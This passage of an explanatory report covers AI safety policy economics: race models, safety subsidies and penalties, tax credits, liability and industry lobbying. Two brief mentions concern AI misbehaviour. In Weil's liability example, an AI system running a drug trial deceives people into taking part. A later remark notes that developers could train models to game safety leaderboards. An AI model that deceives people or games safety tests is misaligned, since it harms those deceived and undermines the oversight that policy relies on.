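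- a penalty if its plans fall short of that level

All three generally did more for safety than an unrestricted subsidy. The certified subsidy and the penalty could also do significantly more than the safety-only subsidy, both in total and per unit of cost. This is probably because a company that gets discounted safety research can still use its own money to compete harder, while a required level of safety limits how hard it can compete.

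Any company can qualify for the certified subsidy, and it has to meet the standard after it receives the money. A company that was careful before therefore can't take the subsidy and then become reckless. In both respects, the certified subsidy differs from picking a careful company and helping it.

The summary also explains why companies might welcome penalties. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, as Friedman describes it, a penalty can make being careful the better choice for every company. The table uses invented numbers to show what one company earns.

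| Policy | The company's choice | Earnings if its rival is careful | Earnings if its rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careful | 60 | 25 |
| None | Reckless | 75 | 40 |
| Penalty of 20 for failing | Careful | 60 | 25 |
| Penalty of 20 for failing | Reckless | 55 | 20 |
| Subsidy of 20 for passing | Careful | 80 | 45 |
| Subsidy of 20 for passing | Reckless | 75 | 40 |

Without a policy, both companies are reckless and earn 40 each. With the penalty, both are careful and earn 60 each, and nobody pays the fine. The subsidy also makes both companies careful, but the government has to pay each of them 20 every time it works, while a penalty that works costs the government only the inspections.

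The penalty has to be large enough to change how companies behave, though. If it were 10, a reckless company would still earn more than a careful one whatever its rival did. Both would stay reckless and end up with 30 each after paying the fine, and the race would be as dangerous as before.

### When rivals reward and punish each other

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines when a race needs such incentives at all. In its model, two developers compete for a large prize. A safe developer moves at speed 1, and an unsafe one moves faster, at speed *s* (in the previous model, *s* meant the odds of safety). If the unsafe developer wins, there is some chance of a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Developers copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

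Suppose that unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. If two safe developers earn an average of 1 each, two unsafe developers earn 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 each. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, so it earns 2 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the safe one earns almost nothing. Unsafe development therefore spreads, even though everyone would earn more if all developers were safe.

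This conflict between private and shared interests occurs only when the risk is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). Above the lower threshold, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones, but unsafe development still spreads unless the risk is above the upper threshold. The 3 appears because, against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, an unsafe developer wins three times as much as a safe one, before allowing for speed and disasters. The unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while the safe developer wins half against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one.

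At a speed of 1.5, the conflict occurs when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without any incentive. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for both. For example, at a risk of 20%, two unsafe developers earn 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 each.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, or reward other safe developers by speeding them up. Either action also slowed the developer that took it. When the risk was in the range of conflict, punishment usually reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver a lot but sped up the receiver by much more. When the risk was below that range, highly effective punishment suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and rewards did not cause it.

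They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that penalties may work better once the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

In this model, rival developers provide the incentives, for example by reporting misconduct, refusing to collaborate, or sharing staff and knowledge. It therefore doesn't compare government policies, although Jensen and colleagues describe it as one in which a government taxes unsafe development or subsidises safe development. A developer that rewards others slows itself down, so it always does worse than a safe developer that accepts rewards and gives none. Rewarding therefore stays rare, which is partly why it doesn't hold back useful innovation. A government that paid for rewards out of taxes wouldn't face this competitive disadvantage, so its subsidies might hold back useful innovation more.

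The 33% threshold also doesn't account for harm to the public, because a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that took the risk. Jones treated a 1% chance of catastrophe as a reason for enormous spending, but in this model a 1% risk would be a reason to go faster. If outsiders could be harmed, society would want caution at much lower levels of risk, and penalties would be less likely to count as over-regulation.

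### Do people behave as the race model predicts?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The more often someone chose the unsafe move, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

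The two higher levels, 60% and 90%, fall on either side of the 78% threshold, so the simple theory predicts much safer behaviour at 90%. But Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. People were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and falling behind tended to make them less careful.

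If companies behave the same way, increasing an already large penalty may achieve little while a rival is pulling ahead. But the participants were volunteers playing a short game, and Fernández Domingos and Han found the effect of rivalry in exploratory analysis, after their planned tests had found no effect. The typical rate of unsafe choices also differed more between the 10% group and the other two groups, so the level of risk may still matter when it starts low.

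### Adding a public authority

Later models include the regulators that Han and colleagues left out. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) treats regulators as self-interested organisations that may not do their job well without an incentive. If the government rewards good regulators, and AI isn't too risky to use, some developers build safe systems and some users trust them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators. Its regulators have to pay for thorough audits and earn a reward when they catch an unsafe developer. In both models, penalties on developers depend on rewards for regulators.

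Small incentives can fail completely. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), strong punishment makes safe development worthwhile in the long run, but weak enforcement lets unsafe developers survive or even take over. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) combines government rewards with punishments in a model of AI companies, users and regulators. When both incentives were weak, cooperation collapsed from all 64 starting points tested, which ranged from mostly cooperative to mostly uncooperative. Stronger incentives could sustain cooperation. That model is about misinformation rather than a race, but the result matches the earlier example in which a fine of 10 changed nothing.

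Strong penalties bring back the risk of over-regulation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) finds that punishing every unsafe developer can leave society worse off in some short development races. It proposes letting developers publicly commit to safe procedures instead, so that their rivals know what to expect.

### Can companies cancel out the benefit?

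Even a policy that increases safety work may achieve less than it seems to, because safer technology can make racing more attractive. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a period when AI increasingly automates AI research. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but each one counts only its own losses when it decides how fast to go, and each hopes to win a commercial prize by finishing early.

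In the baseline, each laboratory spends 50% of its computing on capability research and 5% on safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. The period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes the length and the probability from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations rather than estimates. The table shows the results under different rules.

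| Rule for every laboratory | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on safety (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| 10% on safety | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| 5% on safety, with a limit on speed that adds 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| 5% on safety, with the speed limit that is best for the laboratories | 0.06% | 6% |

More safety work reduces the risk, but the laboratories respond by racing faster. Gan finds a similar effect when safety research becomes more productive, which successful grants might achieve. A 25% improvement in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But the laboratories speed up, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction, so the risk falls only to 66%.

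Gan emphasises how much more a common speed limit achieves. But the 6% figure requires laboratories to almost stop capability research and stretches the period to 69 months. A limit that adds only a year lowers the risk to 47%, which isn't far below the 53.6% from spending a quarter of all computing on safety. The model also probably exaggerates how much companies would speed up when they spend that quarter on safety. It has them spend the other 75% on capability research, which leaves no computing for customers. This works in the model because it leaves out income from sales, which a real company would need to pay for its chips.

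Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about safety research. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, each has a reason to wait for safety to catch up, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of danger, they could either race or wait, depending on what each expects the other to do.

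In this model, faster progress on safety makes waiting easier to sustain because companies don't have to wait as long. In Gan's model, it encourages racing by making speed less dangerous. A funder can't tell from theory alone which effect would be larger. Neither model suggests that safety research can end the race by itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can continue even when safety improves almost as fast as companies can develop capabilities.

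Giving companies more resources can also make AI development either safer or more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of companies. With few competitors, companies may use extra resources for safety as well as speed, so taxing or restricting those resources could reduce safety. Beyond a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, and extra resources increase the danger. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as favouring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The three also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety before speed, because it could encourage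 private companies to be more careful.

### What if nobody can measure safety?

All of these models assume that someone can observe safety, or at least how fast companies are moving. In the model by Han and colleagues, developers know whether their rival acted safely in the previous round. Jensen's certified subsidy and penalty need an auditor who can tell from a company's plans how safe its system will be. Current tests are far from able to do this, and many partly measure general capability.

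Poor measurement weakens both subsidies and penalties. In the earlier table, a reckless company gains 15 over a careful one, so a penalty must cost it more than 15 on average. If inspectors catch only half of reckless companies, the fine has to be above 30. If they catch one in ten, it has to be above 150, twice the most a reckless company earns in the example. Similarly, if half of reckless companies get a certificate by mistake or by relabelling their work, the subsidy has to rise above 30, and some of the money goes to reckless companies.

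In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, voluntary restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. Requiring companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do could therefore help, even without a subsidy or a fine.

### What if companies enter or leave?

The race models also fix the number of competitors in advance. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both compare markets of different sizes, but subsidies and penalties don't change the size in either comparison. In reality, subsidies make an industry more profitable, which may attract new companies, and penalties may drive some out. Tsoy notes that very strict rules could make a developer leave the market.

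The effect of a subsidy or penalty on the number of competing companies could matter more than its direct effect on safety. In Gan's baseline, adding a fourth company raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, while removing one of the three lowers it to 53%. A subsidy that made each company somewhat safer could still increase the total risk if it drew in another competitor. A penalty could reduce the risk by pushing a company out, but only if that company stopped developing advanced AI instead of moving to a country without the penalty.

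## How would a safety subsidy or a charge on danger be designed?

A law that subsidizes safety or charges for danger has to define what earns the money or triggers the charge, and somebody has to check the claims. A game theorist can skip these details and write the subsidy or penalty as a single number. American lawyers and campaigners have proposed several such laws since 2024. Most rely on the tax system or the courts, which already have staff and procedures for moving money between companies and the public.

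### A 25% credit for safety research

In March 2025, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit for safety research, meaning an amount that a company subtracts from its tax bill. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* sets out, the credit would be worth 25% of a company's qualifying spending. To claim it, the company would have to:

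- spend more on this research than it did the year before
- publish its findings, leaving out anything dangerous to reveal
- maintain a public policy on how it assesses and controls the risks of its models

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax office, would run the scheme. It would end after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and would require Congress to review the results.

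The credit would cover research on governance, security against attacks, robustness, bias, alignment, transparency, privacy, and "human-AI collaboration". The last could include a lot of ordinary product design, such as making a chatbot easier to work with.

The publication rule is better targeted, because it pays companies for knowledge that their rivals can use. The safety policy rule is looser. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, adds that the policy should specify what the company will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. But the proposal doesn't set that threshold, so a lax policy could qualify as easily as a strict one.

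### How much would a company get?

The group's formula is ambiguous about whether the 25% credit applies only to the increase in a company's safety spending or to all of it. If a company raises its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million, the credit is $5 million on the first reading and $30 million on the second. The second reading fits the proposal better, because the proposal lists exceeding last year's spending as a condition for getting the credit. In Haykel's example, a company that spends $40 million gets 25% of the whole amount, or $10 million.

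But Haykel then describes the $10 million as tax-free income, which is worth much less than a credit. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, the company would save $2.1 million. The table shows how both ambiguities affect the company that went from $100 million to $120 million.

| Spending that counts | Saving if it is a true credit | Saving if it is tax-free income |
|---|---|---|
| Only the $20 million increase | $5 million | $1.05 million |
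| All $120 million | $30 million | $6.3 million |

Applying the credit to all spending would be wasteful. Even if the credit caused the whole $20 million increase, the government would pay $1.50 for each new dollar of research, compared with 25 cents if the credit applied only to the increase. A tiny increase could also earn a large credit. A company that spent $100 million two years in a row would get nothing, while one that spent one dollar more in the second year would get $25 million.

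Paying only for the increase solves both problems but creates another, because this year's spending sets next year's baseline. An extra dollar of research earns the company 25 cents this year but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents. If the company values money a year from now at 10% less, the net incentive is only about 2 cents. A company could also collect $10 million every second year, without raising its average spending, by alternating between $80 million and $120 million.

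The existing US credit for research of all kinds handles this better. Under the simpler of two formulas that Compute Law Blog describes, a company gets a credit of 14% of its research spending above half its average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of spending earns 14 cents now and reduces later credits by 7 cents, so half of the incentive remains. A company that spent $100 million a year for three years and then $120 million would receive $9.8 million for the fourth year.

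### Credits for buyers, government contracts and medals

*Racing to Safety* (2026), by Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, proposes a broader set of tax incentives: a research credit, a credit for customers who buy safe systems, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

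*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a customer credit worth 10% of the price of using a certified model. A business that spent $1 million on a certified model would get $100,000 back. The developer could therefore charge 11% more than an uncertified rival, and its customers would pay no more after the credit. Foreign developers would also have a reason to get certified, as Korean and Japanese manufacturers did when the United States rewarded energy-efficient products. A developer with no profits would benefit too, because its customers would claim the credit.

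The customer credit could be very expensive, since it would mostly pay for purchases that businesses were going to make anyway. If businesses spent $50 billion a year on certified systems, the credit would cost $5 billion, or 500 times the budget of CAISI, the American testing body. Any extra sales would also help developers pay for their next model.

Certification is the harder problem. Arbel wants to certify properties including "resistance to deceptive alignment", but there is no measure of this comparable to a refrigerator's electricity use. Arbel suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

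Taking back tax benefits would be a weak penalty by itself. A company that received $30 million and then caused $1 billion of damage would repay at most $30 million, and one that had never claimed the credit would repay nothing. Reckless developers could therefore avoid the penalty by not applying. An earlier, tougher draft of the scheme included extra taxes on companies that created preventable risks, with the revenue going to independent safety research, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it.

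Arbel also suggests rewards outside the tax system. Companies that led on safety would get priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. A presidential medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year, provided they published some of their safety methods. McGinnis rejected prizes because the government couldn't define the goal beforehand. A medal for finished work partly avoids this problem, because judges may recognise an advance they couldn't have specified.

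Arbel's evidence for medals is mixed. An analysis for the agency that runs a national award for business quality estimated the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have about half as many injuries as the average for their industries, but safe workplaces are also more likely to apply and qualify. Arbel argues that companies can't easily fake prestige. The respect of other researchers may be hard to fake, but developers could train their models to do well on a public safety leaderboard, as they do for any other test.

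### What the orphan drug credit paid for

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged American companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. It gave them a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials and seven years of exclusive sales. At first, a company had to show that its drug would be unprofitable, and hardly any companies responded. In 1984, Congress changed the test to whether the disease affected fewer than 200,000 Americans, which was much easier to prove but also easier to exploit.

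*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared trials for rare diseases with trials for slightly more common ones, before and after the law. The law increased the annual number of new trials by 68% for diseases that doctors already recognised as rare. This is good evidence that the incentives produced research that would not otherwise have happened.

For the rarest diseases, however, the increase lasted only a few years and probably came from drugs that companies had already invented and shelved. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) suggests that this is because a tax credit lowers the cost of research without raising the revenue from a successful drug. A safety credit would probably have the same limit and do least for research on controlling future AI systems.

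Companies also learned to split common diseases into rare ones. A company could get approval to treat a small group of patients, collect the credit, and then sell the drug to many others with the same disease. The 2006 draft estimated that about 25% of the trials the law generated involved these artificial divisions, and that at least 10% were relabelled trials that would have happened anyway.

The published version, Yin (2009), *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, found less relabelling. Divided diseases made up half of the total response to the law, but only 10% of this half would have happened without it, so pure relabelling was about 5% of the total. A safety credit could lead to more relabelling, because "alignment" is much harder to define than a disease with fewer than 200,000 patients.

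Even a clear definition can produce odd results. In March 2020, a Covid-19 drug made by Gilead qualified as an orphan drug because the United States had recorded only 44,183 cases. As the law blog Written Description explained, the drug would have kept that status no matter how many people later caught the disease. Gilead gave up the status after public criticism.

Critics say that the credit often went to companies that didn't need it. Endpoints News' *When orphan drugs are blockbusters* reports a study of 315 drugs in which the typical orphan drug sold $719 million over five years, not far below the $812 million for other drugs. Knowledge Ecology International (2026), which campaigns for cheaper medicines, uses Treasury estimates to put the credit's cost at $26.7 billion between 1994 and 2025. Congress cut the rate from 50% to 25% starting in 2018. From then to 2025, the credit cost about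 $70 million for each new orphan drug.

High sales don't prove that a subsidy was unnecessary, because the company could not have been sure in advance that the drug would succeed. As a compromise, One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) proposes that companies repay the credit if a drug earns so much that they would probably have developed it anyway. Eyal-Cohen also has an article in progress called *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall* (Eyal, 2026). A similar rule would be difficult to apply to AI because a safety method rarely has sales of its own.

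Evidence from other research credits also suggests that much of the money goes to work already planned. *The effects on clinical trial activity of direct funding and taxation policy*, a review of policies in several countries, describes a generous Australian tax break that led companies to spend an extra $1.67 million for every $10 million they had planned. If AI companies responded the same way, a company that planned to spend $100 million on safety would spend $116.7 million. A 25% credit on that total would cost the government $29.2 million for $16.7 million of new research.

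### Could a credit change what developers do?

Arbel regards relabelling as the most serious objection to a research credit and proposes audits to catch it, but also thinks companies already have such strong reasons to invest in capabilities that it would be irrational to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. This is a fair reply to the fear that the credit would pay for additional capability research. But a company could also relabel work it was already doing, such as training on human feedback, and claim the credit without changing that work. Some drug companies relabelled trials even though they had plenty of money.

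Safety is difficult to measure, but Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability development. According to Narotzki, they would start with broad types of spending that an auditor could verify, such as staff training and tests against attacks, and refine the list later. A tax office can check that a company paid for a test, but it would need outside experts to judge whether the test was any good.

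Another objection is that $30 million is very little to a company that spends billions on computing. Arbel replies that the credit only has to influence the next decision, such as which team gets a new group of chips. With a full 25% credit, $100 million of computing would cost the company $75 million if it went to safety. That would lead the company to choose safety if using the chips for capabilities was worth less than a third more to it than using them for safety. In a close race, capabilities could easily be worth much more. When OpenAI refused its Superalignment team's requests, it was short of chips, and a smaller tax bill would not have produced more of them.

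A company with no taxable profit has no tax bill to reduce. It can save the existing research credit for up to 20 years, but the delay makes the credit less valuable. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $30 million that the company can't use for five years is worth about $19 million today. Haykel suggests paying such companies in cash or letting them sell their credits. Cash would turn the credit into a grant, except that no panel of experts would choose the research. If a company sold a $30 million credit for $27 million, $3 million of public money would go to the buyer.

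A safety credit would also have to compete with subsidies for capability research. The existing research credit covers some rented computing, but not if the company claiming it is the computer's "primary user". In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to relax this rule, according to *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), a Bloomberg Tax column supporting the request. The change would make computing cheaper for both safety and capability research, so a safety credit would have less influence on the choice between them.

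### Making developers pay for harm

A charge on danger has to reflect how dangerous a system is. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Weil (2024) argues that courts are better placed than tax officials to set the charge. Governments can tax carbon because they know roughly how much harm each ton does, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, the risk a training run adds is hard to estimate, but it is often possible to trace an accident to the system that caused it.

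Weil wants developers to face strict liability, which means paying for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. Under the usual rule of negligence, a developer that followed accepted safety practices would not have to pay, so it would have little reason to look for better ones. Under strict liability, it would have a reason to take any precaution that prevents enough harm to justify its cost. Courts would also not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field where even experts are unsure.

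Neither rule deters a catastrophe so large that the developer couldn't pay for it. Weil proposes charging developers more for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. It therefore divides that $2 billion among the victims as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of compensation.

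These damages give the right incentive only if a warning accident is certain to happen. If using the system had a one in ten chance of causing one, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer's expected cost to be $2 billion. With a one in 100 chance, it would have to be $200 billion, and the developer might again be unable to pay. Weil acknowledges that the approach works badly if such accidents are unlikely. It could also fail if developers found cheap ways to prevent small accidents that did not make large ones less likely.

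American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they resist awards many times larger than the harm. In this example the ratio is 200 to one. Weil wants legislatures to change these rules in advance, because companies respond to the damages they expect and courts might take too long to do so. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

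To deal with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause, Weil would require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough money to cover itself, would not be allowed to deploy its system. This is close to licensing, except that an insurance company makes the decision. Weil also supports subsidies, in the form of prizes and public research, for safety methods that rivals can copy.

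### Sharing the cost among rivals

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI developer can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe it causes, the other developers should cover the rest. Riskier developers would pay a larger share, just as riskier US banks pay more for deposit insurance. Because a rival's accident could cost them billions, Friedman expects developers to watch each other, agree on safety practices and share alignment tools.

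In the earlier example, a $100 million precaution saved a company only $25 million a year, because the company could pay at most $50 billion in damages. If four rivals also had to pay up to $50 billion each, the precaution would save the five companies $125 million between them, so it would be worth buying for the group. The company would still save only $25 million, so its rivals would have to pay for most of the precaution or force the company to take it. Damages above $250 billion would also remain uncovered.

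Sharing the cost could make each company more careless, so Friedman would usually make the responsible company pay all it can before the others contribute. The others' payments could instead be loans. Friedman also points out that under present law the public already bears the cost of a company's carelessness, whereas the company's rivals could do something about that carelessness.

Setting each company's share is harder. Friedman suggests estimating each company's riskiness from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a company is, so a careful large developer could owe more than a reckless small one. A better formula would use safety tests, but companies would then have billions of dollars at stake in the results.

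### Taxing AI activity

A tax can collect money before any accident happens. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI, which are to discourage harm, to compensate people who bear AI's costs, and to pay for oversight. In theory, a tax meant to discourage harm should equal the damage that each extra unit of the activity causes. Faivre and Cen conclude that estimates of catastrophic risk are too speculative to set a tax this way. A government would have to tax something it can measure instead.

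| What the government taxes | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI services | Everyday use by customers | Training new models |
| Rented data-centre computing | Training and everyday use | Companies with their own data centres |
| Data-centre electricity | Training and everyday use, whoever owns the building | Data centres abroad |
| Unusually high profits | Companies that gain most from AI | Developers that make a loss |

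None of these taxes would depend on how careful a developer is. A tax on computing would even charge a company for running more safety tests. Profit taxes, like tax credits, have no effect on a developer that spends everything it earns on the race.

Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but they warn that companies might pass the tests while changing little about the real risk. A tax also encourages companies to describe AI work as something else or move it into a separate firm. One of Faivre and Cen's remedies is to tax companies according to how they advertise themselves, since a company that told investors it sold AI would find it hard to deny this to the tax office.

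A tax to pay for oversight would be much simpler because the rate would not have to match the danger. A tax of 0.1% on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's annual budget. It would be too small to change how developers behave, but it could pay for the testing that most of the other proposals depend on. American tobacco companies already pay fees that support their regulator.

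### Companies that move abroad

A company can avoid a tax on data centres by training its models in another country. A tax on sales to domestic customers is harder to escape because it applies wherever the developer is based. Arbel's customer credit has the same advantage, and Weil's insurance rule would too if it covered every system on sale in the country.

Liability is harder to enforce abroad because a court may be unable to collect from a company with no local assets. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. Harm can also cross borders without any sale. If an American company publishes a model that helps a Chinese laboratory catch up, other American companies may take more risks to stay ahead. Weil accepts that a court could not hold the first company responsible for a resulting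 accident.

A research credit gives companies a reason to stay, but it does nothing about dangerous work by companies already abroad. Those companies would benefit only if they chose to use safety methods that credit holders had published.

### A third of the budget

In the 2024 paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This is a quota, not a subsidy, because each company would pay for its own safety work. For public funders, it would be a rule for dividing money they already spend.

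A quota could also slow capability development. If a company spends $6 of every $100 in its research budget on safety and the budget can't grow, a one-third quota would cut its other research from $94 to about $67. To keep spending $94 on other research, it would have to raise safety spending to $47, nearly eight times as much as before. A company that could easily raise more money would therefore slow down much less than one that couldn't.

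Companies under a quota would be strongly tempted to relabel other work as safety work. A third of Anthropic's estimated spending on research computing in 2025 would be about $1.4 billion, while its 6% figure for safety implies roughly $250 million. A company could close much of that gap by counting all its training on human feedback as safety work. Somebody would have to define what counts and enforce it, as with OpenAI's promise of 20%.

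Governments could reduce relabelling by making companies pay into an independent fund. American farmers and manufacturers in some industries already pay into such funds, according to Knowledge Ecology International. Cattle sellers pay $1 per animal towards promotion and research, and makers of concrete blocks pay one cent per block. An AI safety fund could support university researchers and public testing bodies, although they would still need access to the companies' best models.

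Companies might also offer to pay a research levy in exchange for something worth more to them. In 1997, the US Senate considered letting a drug company keep exclusive rights over its test data for ten years instead of five if it gave 3% of the drug's revenue to public research. The plan failed. Knowledge Ecology International traces it to lobbying by Bristol-Myers Squibb, the maker of the cancer drug Taxol. AI developers could similarly offer to fund safety research in return for limits on their liability.

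## What does the AI industry support?

OpenAI proposed a similar bargain in March 2025. Companies would let a federal institute review their models, and in return the government would protect them from some liability and from state rules on the security of the most advanced models, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules and endorsing bills in California. Other companies have changed their positions less, and some of the industry's largest donors have paid to defeat politicians who write such rules.

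### Why a company might welcome or resist a policy

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose the US government gives five AI developers $200 million each for safety research, at a cost of about $3 to the average American. The developers will hire lobbyists to defend the programme, while hardly any taxpayers will notice it. If the government instead charges the developers $200 million each, they have a strong reason to fight the charge, while the average American gains about $3 and a little safety.

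The political scientist James Q. Wilson called policies like the subsidy "client politics". He called policies like the charge "entrepreneurial politics" because they usually need a politician or campaigner to rouse the public. In "interest-group politics", organised groups on both sides have a lot to gain or lose.

On this reasoning, AI companies should support public money for safety and oppose penalties. But the economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why an industry might prefer rules to money. A subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it, whereas a rule that makes entry harder protects the companies already there. A $5 million annual audit would cost a company with $10 billion in annual sales 0.05% of its revenue, but would cost a start-up with $10 million in sales half of its revenue. The large company might support the audit because it hurts smaller rivals more.

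A careful company might also want rules for its rivals. In the earlier race example, a fine of 20 raised both companies' earnings from 40 to 60, because neither had to be reckless to keep up.

A company might support regulation to burden start-ups or to be careful without falling behind competitors, and its public statements could be the same either way. Whether the rule would cost the company anything and whether it would apply to start-ups are better clues to its motives.

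### California's SB 1047

The simple prediction was largely accurate in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty disasters and face penalties if they didn't.

OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, but stressed that it supported federal regulation. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California a bad place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), published by the trade association NetChoice, asked the governor for a veto. It called the harms the bill was meant to prevent "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real".

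Anthropic was a partial exception. It first offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it, and got many of the changes it wanted. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill.

### The state laws that companies now support

The laws that followed required less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois's law also requires outside audits. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief lobbyist, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company supports all three. Anthropic has supported several state transparency laws, and Google says it has backed state bills on safety plans and incident reporting.

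Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) points out that most of the leading laboratories already have published safety plans, so they can support a law that requires one without changing much. Such a law does stop them from quietly dropping the plan later, and it also binds any rival that hasn't written one.

OpenAI also helped shape the California and New York laws it endorsed, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), which reports that the company has hired more people to work on state policy. Lehane calls the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that if enough large states pass similar laws, they create a national standard without Congress. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes this as a backup plan that OpenAI adopted because the industry's push for a friendly federal law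 was failing.

Lehane gives another reason for the change, saying that a recent jump in what OpenAI's models can do led the company to reconsider some bills it had declined to endorse. Both explanations could be true, and OpenAI's support for the Illinois audits is some evidence for his, since audits cost more than publishing a plan. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which often criticises OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company endorsed them.

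OpenAI still wants limits on what states do. In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews and national security to the federal government. A proposal in Massachusetts would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In a September post, Lehane supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, so OpenAI may have objected to the details.

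### Testing without the power to stop a release

The companies disagree most about what should happen when a model fails a test. The table is based on *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares their main policy statements.

| Company | Government testing | Power to stop a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency would test the most advanced models | Yes, if there is a significant risk of catastrophe | Yes, with random assignment of assessors |
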